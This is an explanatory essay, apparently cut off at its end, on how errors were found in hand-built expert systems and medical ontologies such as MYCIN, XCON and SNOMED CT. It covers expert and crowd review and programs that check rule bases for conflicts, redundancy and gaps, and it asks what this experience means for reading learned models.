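# What the upkeep of hand-built expert systems shows about checking what an AI system knows

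## Rule bases, ontologies and the claim that they could be checked

An expert system is a program that applies specialist knowledge, written down by people, to problems that would otherwise need a human expert. Researchers began building these programs in the 1960s, and if-then rules became a common way to write the knowledge during the 1970s. A collection of these rules is called a rule base. A separate program, the inference engine, selects the rules that apply to a case and draws conclusions from them. Other builders wrote their knowledge as an ontology, a structured list of concepts and the relations between them that a program can reason over. Both are hand-built, meaning that people write the knowledge explicitly and others can open the file and read it.

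From early on, expert systems were supposed to be easy to read and change. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe worked at Stanford University on MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of their 1984 book on the project, defines an expert system as one that solves complex problems at an expert's level, is understandable, and takes in new knowledge easily.

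### One rule and how a program chains it to others

One of MYCIN's rules, RULE036, amounts to this:

> IF the organism is Gram-negative,
> and it has the shape of a rod,
> and it grows without oxygen,
> THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is a bacteroides.

The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two classes, and bacteroides are a group of gut bacteria. MYCIN stored the rule as a short piece of code in the programming language LISP. Van Melle explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* that the code was regular enough in form for the program to produce the English version itself.

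The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for the strength of the evidence. Buchanan and Shortliffe's closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, relates it to probability. If h is the hypothesis and e the evidence, the factor is roughly

(P(h given e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. A physician who put the chance of bacteroides at 20 percent before the tests and 68 percent after them would write 0.6, because 0.48 divided by 0.8 is 0.6. But the same chapter concedes that the factors were never pure probabilities. Experts also folded in the danger of failing to treat an organism, and the builders came to think of the number as a measure of importance. So anyone can read the 0.6, and still not know how much of it is likelihood and how much is caution.

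MYCIN's engine worked backward from a goal, such as identifying an unknown organism that a laboratory had grown from a patient's blood.

1. The engine retrieves every rule whose conclusion concerns the identity of an organism. RULE036 is on that list.
2. It discards any rule with a condition that the facts already contradict. If the organism is round, RULE036 drops out here.
3. Where a condition is still open, the engine makes it a new goal and retrieves the rules that could settle it.
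4. If no rule settles it, the program puts a question to the physician. If the physician cannot answer, the engine ignores the rule.
5. When all the conditions hold, the engine records bacteroides with a strength of 0.6, or less if some of the facts are uncertain, and goes on to the other rules about identity.

Other rules can now use this result as a fact. RULE060, which Shortliffe prints in *Details of the Consultation System*, has one condition, that the organism is bacteroides. It concludes with a list of five drugs to choose from, headed by clindamycin and chloramphenicol. Neither rule refers to the other, and they connect only because RULE060 tests the organism's identity, which the first rule draws a conclusion about.

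Some engines work in the opposite direction, starting from the facts. XCON, first called R1, worked out complete configurations for computers that customers had ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation. Its author, McDermott, writes in *The Formative Years* that on each cycle the engine picks one of the rules whose conditions hold, applies it, and checks the conditions again. If one matching rule covers all the facts that another covers and more, the engine treats it as the special case and chooses it over the other. A new rule can therefore stop an old one from firing even though nobody has changed the old one.

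### What an ontology adds

MYCIN's rules all had the same format, whatever kind of statement they expressed. *Major Lessons from This Work* lists seven kinds that the engine could not distinguish, including chance associations, causes, definitions and classifications such as "viral meningitis is a kind of infection". An ontology has a separate form for classifications, the is-a relation.

SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Basics*, an introduction to a large terminology for medical records, uses the example of bacterial pneumonia, which has an is-a relation to pneumonia. That relation lets a program searching for patients with pneumonia also return those whose records carry only the narrower code, without anyone writing a rule for the search. According to SNOMED International's *Root and Top Level Concepts*, every active concept except the root of the hierarchy has at least one is-a relation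 to a broader concept, so a program can draw inferences along the whole chain. But an editor who puts a broad concept in the wrong place also misplaces everything beneath it.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that the knowledge is well formed, consistent and built as specified. Validation checks that the answers are right for the real cases the system is meant for, and a system can pass either check while failing the other.

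John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, once told MYCIN that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient. MYCIN accepted the entry, as *Major Lessons from This Work* reports in a footnote. The same chapter cites a MYCIN rule by which a male patient is not pregnant, but the program apparently lacked any statement linking amniotic fluid, which surrounds a foetus, to pregnancy. Nothing in the episode points to a malformed or contradictory rule, so a checker that compared the rules with one another would have had nothing to flag, and MYCIN passes verification on this point even though it fails validation.

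A checking program can also report a fault that makes no answer wrong. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, give a pair of rules, one concluding G from D, E and F and the other concluding G from D and F alone. The longer rule is redundant, and a checking program should report it, but if the rules are plain yes-or-no statements, it doesn't change any answer.

Validation needs test cases and people to judge the results. In October and November 1979 Digital gave XCON its 50 most recent orders and had six experts examine the output. By McDermott's account, they spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, some in the rules and some in the database of components, all easy to fix. Even if each mistake was in a different order, 38 of the 50 orders were right, or 76 percent, against a target of 75 percent.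 The experts judged XCON fit for regular use.

### Three parts of transparency

People who call a rule base transparent may mean that a person can read its parts, follow the steps to an answer, or edit a part directly. These are easy to confuse because MYCIN offered some of each, but in practice a system can offer one without the others.

A person can read every rule in a rule base and still not understand the whole. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) counts a single perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, among the models that a human can think through as a whole, but excludes rule-based systems with too many rules. Long before, Davis and King illustrated the difficulty by comparing a short conventional routine for adding two digits with five rules for the same task. The routine is a plain loop that counts upward. One of the rules fires when N has a value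 and a second symbol, NN, does not yet exist, and NN is there partly to keep the rule from firing again. To follow such rules, a reader has to keep all the stored facts in mind and scan every rule at every step. The comparison is a little unfair, since the rules also store the sums they work out. Davis and King conclude that reading a rule base tends to show what knowledge it may contain better than how it works.

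The trace records which rules fired, and in what order, to produce an answer. MYCIN's builders used it for commands that let a physician question the program's advice. But a trace covers only what the builders put into rules. MYCIN at first chose drugs with ordinary LISP code, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the program could not then justify its choice of therapy in the way it justified its diagnoses.

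Direct editing kept the medical experts interested because Shortliffe could quickly show them what followed from the rules they had proposed at each meeting. But being able to change a rule does not mean being able to predict reliably how the change will affect the other rules.

Writers on machine learning divide the subject differently. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes the transparency of the whole model, of its components and of the algorithm that trained it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same three names but applies the third to the computation from input to output. Neither scheme covers editing, which upkeep requires.

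### The original claim

Davis and King call a program highly modular if a programmer can add, delete or replace any unit "with no unanticipated change to other functional units". They thought rules came close to this ideal because of how they interact. In a conventional program, one procedure calls another by name, so removing an arbitrary procedure will generally cripple the whole program. In a pure rule-based program, rules do not call each other. They affect each other only through the shared store of facts, and each includes the conditions under which it is relevant. Ideally, each rule is "an independent chunk of knowledge", and many such systems will still behave sensibly as a programmer removes rule after rule. The restricted format also allows a program to search the rules for contradictions and redundancies.

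The MYCIN group made the same case from experience. Van Melle wrote that one could add, delete or modify single rules without drastically affecting overall performance. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* says that experts could find the sources of performance problems "with relative ease" because the rules were readable and modular. It also says that one of the project's original design goals was to make errors straightforward to correct, ideally without changing the program's code.

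"No unanticipated change" is a strict standard, but "no drastic effect" leaves room for a good deal of harm. Sensible behaviour can also be wrong. A program that still gives plausible answers after losing a rule fails silently, because its users get no sign that the rule is gone. MYCIN's builders deliberately gave it several overlapping lines of reasoning to a conclusion, so that a few wrong or missing rules would do no damage. This protects the patient but makes a wrong rule harder to find, because the answers that would expose it still come out right.

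*Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that MYCIN's rules were not fully independent either. Some experts set each certainty factor on its own merits, while others set it relative to those in neighbouring rules. The engine also ignored evidence that did not exceed a threshold of 0.2, and people sometimes wrote rules with the threshold in mind. For example, two rules that each gave 0.1 for streptococcus were not enough, by themselves, to put it on the list of possible causes. A reader who sees only one of those rules cannot tell that its author chose the number for this effect. The chapter concludes that analysing the written rules gave useful cues but was insufficient, and that running the knowledge base on cases appeared to be the best test of it.

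Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that rules were supposed to make knowledge easier to manage, but that maintenance was still expensive, though well worth the cost. They considered XCON a real success and thought explicit knowledge made it easier to extend.

Whether the claim held up is a matter of record, because people kept hand-built systems of several kinds running and wrote about the work:

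- MYCIN grew to about 500 rules and did well in evaluations, but its builders retired its knowledge base in 1978 without a trial on hospital wards.
- XCON went into regular use at Digital in 1980 and grew from about 750 rules into the thousands.
- GARVAN-ES1 wrote interpretations of thyroid hormone tests for a laboratory in Sydney.
- QMR, short for Quick Medical Reference, suggested diagnoses in internal medicine from hand-compiled profiles of diseases.
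- Cyc is an attempt, begun in 1984, to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, at the cost of decades of labour.
- SNOMED CT is still in use and under revision; the National Library of Medicine in the United States lists an international edition dated November 2026.
- Hospital alert rules are if-then rules in electronic record systems that warn clinicians about, for example, a dangerous combination of drugs.

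### Learned models and the question they raise

A learned model, such as a large language model, holds whatever it knows about bacteria somewhere in a very large number of numerical values, not in a list of statements that someone wrote. Training adjusts these values until the model's outputs fit the examples or score well. An engineer with access to the model can print any value, follow the arithmetic from input to output and overwrite a value directly, so all three parts of transparency are present in a thin sense. But a single value does not correspond to a claim about bacteroides, so the engineer cannot tell by looking which one to correct. Interpretability research tries to work out from the model's internal numbers what it represents and computes.

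Much of the hope for that research rests on the assumption that errors become easier to find and fix once people can read what a system knows. People who built expert systems by hand could read that knowledge from the start. Did this make errors easier to find or to fix, and for which tasks? How much of their experience applies to models whose knowledge nobody wrote?

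## Finding errors by reading the knowledge

The simplest way to look for errors in a hand-built system is to have specialists in the subject read its statements and mark the false ones. Most of the published evidence on how well this works comes from medical and biological ontologies, because several research groups have had specialists read samples of them and count the faults. They use samples because the ontologies are too large to read in full. For example, the December 2025 international edition of SNOMED CT has over 378,000 concepts and 1.33 million relationships, according to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026).

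### How an expert review works

The Gene Ontology is a vocabulary that biologists use to label what genes do. *Is the crowd better as an assistant or a replacement* (Mortensen, Telis and colleagues, 2016) describes a review of it in enough detail to follow each step.

1. The team chose a sample. A program listed is-a relations that no editor had written but that followed from two or more written statements taken together, because the team expected more errors there. Of these, 329 had a written definition for both concepts, and the team drew 200 of them at random.
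2. Five specialists judged each relation separately. They saw it as an English sentence, with the two definitions beside it, and marked it correct or incorrect.
3. Where the five disagreed, they read one another's anonymous verdicts and comments and voted again. A verdict stood if at least four of the five supported it.

The five panel members agreed on 124 relations in the first round. After the second round they were unanimous on 32 more and split four to one on another 25, and the team dropped the remaining 19. The panel found 16 errors. Nine were responses to chemicals, such as ozone, listed under "response to acid", and five were responses to metals or their compounds listed under "response to transition metal nanoparticle". The team blamed unclear definitions of "acid" and "metal", so most of the 16 errors come from two underlying mistakes. The ontology's editors had already corrected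 the acid errors independently, which is good evidence that the panel was right about those.

A person reading the file from top to bottom would not have seen any of these 200 relations. The version under review held about 98,000 logical statements, which implied about 525,000 is-a relations that nobody had written. The specialists could read these relations only after a program had worked them out.

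### What reviewers find

SNOMED CT did worse in a similar exercise. In *Using the wisdom of the crowds to find critical errors*, Mortensen, Minty and colleagues (2014) asked specialists and a paid online crowd to check 200 of SNOMED CT's is-a relations. The researchers chose relations that were widely used in American hospitals and likely to contain errors. The crowd identified 39 previously unreported errors, including the claim that septic shock is a soft-tissue infection. Septic shock is a collapse of the circulation that an infection almost anywhere in the body can cause.

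Other reviews found very different rates. In *Scalable quality assurance for large SNOMED CT hierarchies*, three experts read 300 concepts about bleeding and agreed that 87 were wrong. In *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies* (Zheng, Min and colleagues, 2020), one reviewer read 100 concepts from SNOMED CT's specimen branch and found modelling problems in 14. A second reviewer read 100 gene concepts from the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus and found problems in 62. Half of each sample came from small groups of unusually modelled concepts that a program had flagged as more likely to be wrong, so neither figure is the error rate of the whole branch. When Lee and colleagues tried out their scheme for classifying faults, one of them read 58 concepts for CT scans in the Canadian extension of SNOMED CT and found possible problems in 38.

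These shares run from 8 percent to 66 percent, and some of the spread is probably due to differences in what reviewers counted as a problem. All five of the gene errors that Zheng and colleagues print are missing statements, such as a gene's link to lung cancer. Most of the problems in the Canadian review were also omissions, and none was recorded as a false statement. For example, the definition of one scan "with contrast" mentions the contrast medium for only one of the four body regions the scan covers.

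Readability helps much less with finding omissions than with finding false statements. A doctor who reads "septic shock is a soft-tissue infection" can object immediately. To notice that the file is missing a link between a gene and lung cancer, the reader has to already know about the link or look it up, and nothing in the file prompts the search.

Reviewers can also disagree about whether a statement is wrong. Héja, Surján and Varga (2008), in *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, chose to examine concepts that looked likely to be faulty, so their work gives no error rate. They objected that SNOMED CT classified haemin, a constituent of haemoglobin, as a kind of haemoglobin, and alcoholic drinks as a kind of ethyl alcohol. They accepted that the second error matters little to a clinician who only wants to find the right term. But they thought such errors were frequent enough to cast doubt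 on using a program to draw inferences from the hierarchy.

### How far to trust a reviewer

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is a very large vocabulary that combines many medical terminologies. It assigns each concept one or more broad categories, called semantic types, such as "disease or syndrome". In *A study of terminology auditors' performance for UMLS semantic type assignments*, Gu, Elhanan and colleagues (2012) studied how well auditors find wrong assignments among concepts that have a combination of types. Individual auditors were unreliable and performed poorly, as in an earlier pilot. On a sample of 232 concepts, the majority opinion of several auditors was reliable. It also caught a significantly larger share of the real errors than the average individual did, and a significantly larger share of its flags were right.

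The SNOMED CT study shows how much two competent people can differ. Its measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Mortensen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.59 between one expert and another. If two experts each rejected 40 of 200 relations, they would agree on 68 percent by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), and a kappa of 0.59 would mean that they agreed on about 87 percent. They would still disagree about roughly 26 relations, and of the 40 that each expert rejected, the other would have rejected only about 27.

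Adding reviewers helps, but how much depends on how the organisers use the reviewers' flags. Suppose 40 of 200 statements are wrong. Each reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong statements and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the correct ones, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| When a statement counts as suspect | Errors caught, of 40 | False alarms, of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer flags it | 24 | 16 |
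| Any one of three reviewers flags it | 37 | 43 |
| At least two of three flag it | 26 | 4 |

Together, the three catch 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent, of the errors, but someone then has to separate 37 real errors from 43 false alarms. A majority vote removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also discards most of the errors that the extra reviewers found. The second round of voting in the Gene Ontology review partly solves this problem, because a reviewer who has spotted an error can explain it to the others before they vote again.

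Real reviewers are not independent, because they have read the same textbooks and tend to miss the same things. Suppose a fifth of the errors are of a kind that none of three reviewers would recognise, and each reviewer catches 75 percent of the rest. Each catches 60 percent overall, but the three together catch 79 percent, instead of the 94 percent they would catch if they were independent. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can never raise the figure above 80 percent. High agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out this problem, since people with the same blind spot will all accept the same false statement.

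### Reading upward from concepts that matter

SNOMED CT once stated that the foot is part of the pelvis. *Ontology Quality Assurance with the Crowd* (Mortensen, Musen and Noy, 2013) cites this as an error that Rector, Brandt and Schneider found by manual inspection. The statement is well formed, and it contradicts nothing unless another statement places the foot outside the pelvis. But if a program counts a disorder of a part as a disorder of the whole, a search for patients with pelvic disorders will also return patients with a broken toe.

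An expert reading all the anatomy might take a long time to reach that line. *Quality assurance of the content of a large DL-based terminology* (2011) describes a way to find such errors sooner. Reviewers start from the concepts that a particular application needs, and look first at the broader categories above each one instead of the narrower ones below it. When they find an error, they trace it to its root, fix it there, and rerun the classification program to confirm that the fix worked.

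Looking upward is meant to reduce the load on the experts. For example, SNOMED CT classed diabetes as a disorder of the abdomen, an error that Mortensen and colleagues mention. A doctor who starts at diabetes and reads upward has a fairly short list of broader categories to judge, and "disorder of the abdomen" stands out as wrong. Finding the same error by reading downward from "disorder of the abdomen" would mean looking for diabetes among every abdominal disease in the terminology. Similarly, someone who looks up a foot injury and finds it among pelvic disorders knows immediately that something is wrong, even if the faulty statement is several steps away.

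The method also focuses effort on the parts of the terminology where an error would do harm in the application in question, but it leaves unread the parts that the application does not use.

### Seeing inside a model while using it

The reviewers so far were looking for errors, whereas people who use a model are trying to make decisions. Controlled experiments suggest that showing these users a model's workings can make them worse at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The learned model was very simple. It multiplied each feature of the apartment by a fixed weight and added up the results. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the weights, such as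 $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model had either two features or eight.

Seeing the weights did help people understand the model, and those who saw the two-feature version with its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. The researchers then showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which made its price far too high.

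In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who could not. The same thing happened in the second experiment, where 750 new people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price, but those who saw the weights made worse estimates of the apartment's sale price.

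In the third experiment, 1,000 participants priced all the apartments themselves before they knew there would be a model, and this time seeing the weights made no difference to how well they corrected the mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, seeing the weights again made participants worse at correcting mistakes, except among those who also read a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect information overload, in which people busy with the numbers fail to notice that the apartment is odd. The effect of the message fits that explanation but does not prove it.

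The participants were members of the public working online with one kind of model, and their task was to price apartments rather than audit a model. Specialists might do better. But *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, a separate comparison of black-box and interpretable models, also found that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them too much. That study controlled for people's prior beliefs, and over-reliance varied between models that the researchers would have considered equally interpretable.

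The apartment experiments also contain evidence in favour of reading. To design the test, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed apartments that the model would misprice, and they found them by looking at the same weights that hindered people pricing apartments. They could see that the model would put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and they write that this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box.

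### The asthma rule

The best case for reading a learned model comes from pneumonia care. A model predicted patients' risk of death to help decide who should get priority for a hospital bed, and researchers could draw its contents as graphs and heatmaps. *How transparency changed over time* recounts that when they inspected these, they found that the model associated asthma with a lower risk of dying.

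Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals knew this and treated patients with asthma so aggressively that they survived more often than other patients. The model had learned a real pattern in the records, but using the model to set priorities would have given these patients lower priority for the care that was keeping them alive.

Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the prediction was correct for those records. Readers spotted it because the model showed the effect of asthma separately, and anyone with medical knowledge would find that effect absurd. If the same kind of distortion had affected a factor whose true influence was uncertain, the graph would have looked plausible and doctors could easily have missed the error.

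### Cost and scale

Because experts are expensive, Mortensen and colleagues tried to replace them with online workers in a 2013 pilot. They took seven SNOMED CT statements that Rector's group had identified as wrong and seven similar correct ones, and asked 40 workers about each. The majority was right on 12 of the 14.

In the larger study, 25 workers judged each of the 200 relations by marking a sentence such as "Microcephalus is a kind of disorder of brain" true or false. At two cents an answer, this cost $0.50 a relation, compared with $2.00 for the experts. The workers agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

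The crowd did much worse on the Gene Ontology than on SNOMED CT. Mortensen and colleagues measured performance as the probability that the method would rank a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct relation, so guessing scores 0.5. The crowd averaged 0.83 on SNOMED CT but scored between 0.44 and 0.73 on the Gene Ontology, depending on the platform, the pay and how strictly the team selected workers. The workers may have known some anatomy, but few had probably seen a phrase like "stromal side of the thylakoid membrane", and web searches for such terms turned up less useful information. The team concluded that a crowd could reduce the experts' work by checking the easy relations, but could not replace the experts.

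At the SNOMED CT study's prices, checking all 1.33 million relationships in the current edition once would cost about $2.7 million with experts, or $665,000 with a crowd. Either sum is affordable for a terminology used in more than 80 countries, but specialists' time is harder to find. At one minute per relationship, a single reviewer would need about 22,000 hours, or 11 working years. If each member of a panel of five checked every relationship, the panel would need 55 working years in total. Editors would also keep changing the terminology during the review. In practice, specialists read a few hundred statements at a time, and the number of serious errors they find depends heavily on how those statements were chosen.

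## Checking by program for contradictions, redundancy and gaps

A program can compare every rule in a file with every other rule, which no panel of specialists has time to do. It needs no knowledge of medicine, because it looks only for suspicious patterns, called anomalies, in how people wrote the rules. Many anomalies come from errors, but some are harmless or deliberate, so a person who knows the subject has to judge each one.

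*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) sorts anomalies into four families: redundancy, contradiction, circularity and gaps. Three invented rules about drug dosage can illustrate most of them.

### Three rules and six cases

> R1: IF the patient is 65 or over and has poor kidney function, THEN give half the dose.
>
> R2: IF the patient has poor kidney function, THEN give half the dose.
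>
> R3: IF the patient is under 18, THEN give the full dose.

A checker can work through them like this:

1. It collects the rules that draw a conclusion about the same thing, in this case the dose.
2. It lists the facts that those rules test, which are age and kidney function.
3. It divides each fact into the values that matter to the rules. The cut-offs at 18 and 65 give three age bands, and kidney function is either normal or poor.
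4. It writes out every combination, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 cases, and enters the rules that would fire in each.
5. It looks for cases with no rule and cases with more than one.

| Age | Kidney function | Rules that fire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | Normal | R3 | Full dose |
| Under 18 | Poor | R2, R3 | Conflict: half or full |
| 18 to 64 | Normal | None | Gap |
| 18 to 64 | Poor | R2 | Half dose |
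| 65 or over | Normal | None | Gap |
| 65 or over | Poor | R1, R2 | Half dose, twice over |

Two rules conflict if they can both fire in the same case and give incompatible conclusions, as R2 and R3 do for a child with poor kidneys. They are redundant if they fire in the same case and give the same conclusion. In one form of redundancy, called subsumption, one rule only adds a condition to another with the same conclusion. R1 and R2 are an example, like Davis and King's pair of rules, and deleting R1 would not change any patient's dose. A gap, or missing case, is a combination for which no rule fires. Both gaps here concern adults with normal kidneys, who are probably most of the people taking the drug.

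Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe write in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* that, of these, only conflict is certain to be an error. The gaps would be harmless if the software gave the full dose whenever no rule fired. R1 may be left over from an earlier version. But its author may have meant to give older patients a quarter of the dose and typed "half" by mistake. Deleting R1 as redundant would then remove the only sign of the error.

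Redundancy also does more damage in a system that adds up evidence. MYCIN combined two positive certainty factors x and y as x + y(1 − x), so an accidental copy of a rule worth 0.6 would raise the total to 0.84 with no new evidence. But an expert may deliberately add a more specific rule to give the conclusion a little extra weight.

### A wrong dose that no checker notices

Suppose that half the dose is too much for patients with poor kidneys, and that R2 should specify a quarter. The checker still builds the same six cases and reports the same conflict, redundancy and gaps, because the correct dose is not in the file. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, calls this a fundamental limitation of all such programs, which inspect the form of the knowledge base and have no access to knowledge about the real world.

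If R2 had correctly contained "a quarter" from the start, the checker would have found a second conflict, among patients of 65 or over, because R1 would still have contained "half". It finds no conflict there now because both rules contain the same mistake. A checker can only test whether rules agree with one another, so it cannot detect a mistake that people copied into all of them from the same faulty source.

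Builders can also give the program conditions that the rules must never violate. EVA, a set of checking tools from the aerospace company Lockheed, tried to prove that the rules obeyed such conditions. A condition that nobody with poor kidneys may receive more than a quarter of the dose would expose the error in R2. But somebody has to know the right dose and write it down again without copying it from R2.

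### Loops and dead ends

Some anomalies come from the way rules feed into one another, and a table of cases for a single conclusion does not show them. One example is circularity. Suppose one rule concludes that a patient needs the kidney clinic because they have poor kidney function, and another concludes that they have poor kidney function because they need the clinic. An engine that works backward from a goal could go round this loop forever, though many engines detect it and stop. The loop does no harm if the user can enter one of the two facts directly. Otherwise, neither rule will ever fire.

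An unreachable rule can never fire in a real case. Its conditions may exclude one another, or it may test for "very poor" kidney function when the only values a user can enter are "normal" and "poor". A related fault is a rule that fires but whose conclusion is never used. Neither fault produces an error message. Preece and colleagues give an example of the second, a rule that concludes someone is a PROFESOR, with one S, a term that no other rule uses.

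### ONCOCIN's checker

The tabular method comes from a program that Suwa and colleagues described in 1982. They wrote it for ONCOCIN, a rule-based system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. They wanted to check the rules before the rest of the system was ready to run test cases. ONCOCIN's rules suited the method well because each one named the drugs or treatments it applied to and none used certainty factors.

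Their published example concerns the dose of cytoxan in one drug combination. Seven rules tested three facts: whether the patient's blood counts allowed an unreduced dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation. Each fact could be true or false, which makes eight cases. A builder had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to check for any errors this had caused. The checker reported a conflict, a redundant pair of rules and two gaps.

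In the conflict, two rules applied to a patient whose blood counts called for a lower dose, but only one of them lowered it. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so the dose would have depended on which rule it tried first. For each gap, the checker could write out the missing rule in English, leaving the dose blank for an expert to fill in.

The checker also had to account for how the engine chose between rules. One rule gave a different cytoxan dose from another in the same case, but it was a default, which the engine tried only after the ordinary rules had failed, so the checker did not report a conflict.

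Suwa and colleagues report that the checker suggested missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, but they do not give the total number of errors it found. The conflicts and redundancies usually arose because a rule named the wrong drug or treatment and so appeared in the wrong table. Both the specialists and the programmers found the checker's tables much easier to interpret than the separate rules.

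Some of the proposed rules made no sense. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the 1984 version of the work by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, mentions pregnant men and alcoholic infants as combinations that a purely mechanical method would include. But even a false alarm could be useful. The program once flagged a meaningless combination as missing a rule, and while discussing it the team realized that several yes-or-no facts were really alternative values of a single fact.

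### Too many cases

Each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases in the table. Twenty conditions give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases, and 30 give more than a billion.

ONCOCIN's checker kept its tables small by making a separate one for each decision about each drug and treatment. If 20 conditions fall into four unrelated groups of five, the program needs only 4 × 32 = 128 cases. Some rule bases don't divide so well. Preece and colleagues had two, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90 percent of the rules drew conclusions about the same thing.

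CHECK, which Nguyen and colleagues built at Lockheed in the mid-1980s, compared rules in pairs instead of writing out the cases. A rule base with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 124,750 for 500 rules. For each pair, the program recorded how the rules' conditions were related, how their conclusions were related, and whether one rule's conclusion could satisfy a condition of the other. Two rules with the same conditions and the same conclusion were redundant. The program found loops by following the links from conclusions to conditions. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985) lists seven checks, including ones for missing rules and unreachable clauses.

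Comparing rules in pairs was quick but missed many problems. CHECK looked for conflicts only between rules whose conditions matched, so it would not have flagged R2 and R3, which test different facts. The only gaps it looked for were single values that no rule covered.

Comparing rules in pairs also misses anomalies that arise over a chain of rules. If A leads to B and B leads to C, a rule from A to C is redundant, but you can't tell this from any two of the three rules. KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, therefore worked out every minimal set of inputs that could lead to each conclusion through any chain. For a base of 570 rules, it generated 35,000 of these sets and took ten hours.

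COVER, a tool that Preece's group developed at Concordia University in Montreal, followed chains and also looked for gaps along them. To keep the search for gaps manageable, it combined only facts that rules or chains already connected, and it tried small combinations first. If no rule covered a small combination, COVER skipped all the larger ones that contained it. For a rule base with 144 rules and 49 facts with three possible values each, COVER generated about 11,000 cases, while a complete table would have had 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³.

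As a result, COVER may miss a gap that depends on two facts if no rule or chain connects them. It therefore helps least where the builders most need help, with gaps that depend on facts they never realised were related.

### What the checkers found in finished systems

The papers on CHECK present no examples of its use on real knowledge bases, as Preece and colleagues point out, so it is hard to know how useful it was. There is better evidence for COVER. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, applied it to five systems whose developers had already tested them, usually on a large number of cases, and delivered them to their users. Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, gives the counts for four of them:

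| System | Size (rules or similar units) | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, fault diagnosis | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3M, product selection | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| UK health service, care planning | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| Bell Canada, fault diagnosis | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

These total 118, or about six per 100 units. The table lists them all as anomalies and does not give the share that were true errors. It may leave out some harmless ones, since it shows no gaps for Bell Canada, while Preece and Shinghal print a harmless gap from that system. They found that anomalies frequently corresponded to errors, with three notable exceptions: subsumed rules where the engine was sure to pick the more specific one, loops that the designers intended, and gaps where doing nothing was right.

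More than half of the anomalies were in the care-planning system. It was the only one of the five that made extensive use of rules with variables, which apply to a whole class of things. Preece and Shinghal suggest that such rules give the people who write them more opportunity for error.

The NASA system diagnosed faults in a backpack that astronauts used for flying outside the spacecraft. One of its rules was supposed to recognise that the automatic attitude control had failed to correct a roll. The rule required the attitude control to be off and the gyroscope to be on, a combination that could not occur, so it could never have reported the failure. It should have required the attitude control to be on. COVER found the mistake only because it had a declaration that the combination was impossible.

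The care-planning system had a contradiction that a reader could easily miss. One rule said that a homeless patient would not be going home. Another said that every category of home assessment was irrelevant for a homeless patient. "Going home" was one of those categories, so the system could conclude both "no" and "irrelevant" for the same item. Both rules sound sensible, and a reader comparing them would see the clash only by remembering that "going home" was on the list of categories.

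Some of COVER's reports on Bell Canada's system were false alarms. COVER reported a missing rule for the case in which the user had replaced a fuse that had not blown. It also flagged two rules about warning lamps because the conditions of one were a subset of the other's. The advice came out right only because the more specific rule came first in the file and the engine tried rules in that order. Neither rule showed this, so an editor who rearranged the file could have changed the advice without knowing it. The system's maintainers left the rules alone because the correction would have made them more complicated.

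Preece reports that COVER's simplest checks, such as those for impossible conditions and unused conclusions, found the highest percentage of faults. These checks also need the least computation, and their running time grows only in proportion to the number of rules. Boeing adopted KB-Reducer, analysed seven of its own systems with it and found a variety of faults, but the tool's developers considered it very computationally demanding. A sensible routine is to run the simple checks after every few edits and save the search through chains of rules for major revisions. Clearing up the simple faults first also helps, since one conflicting pair of rules can produce a separate report for every chain that passes through it.

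### What a reasoner proves about an ontology

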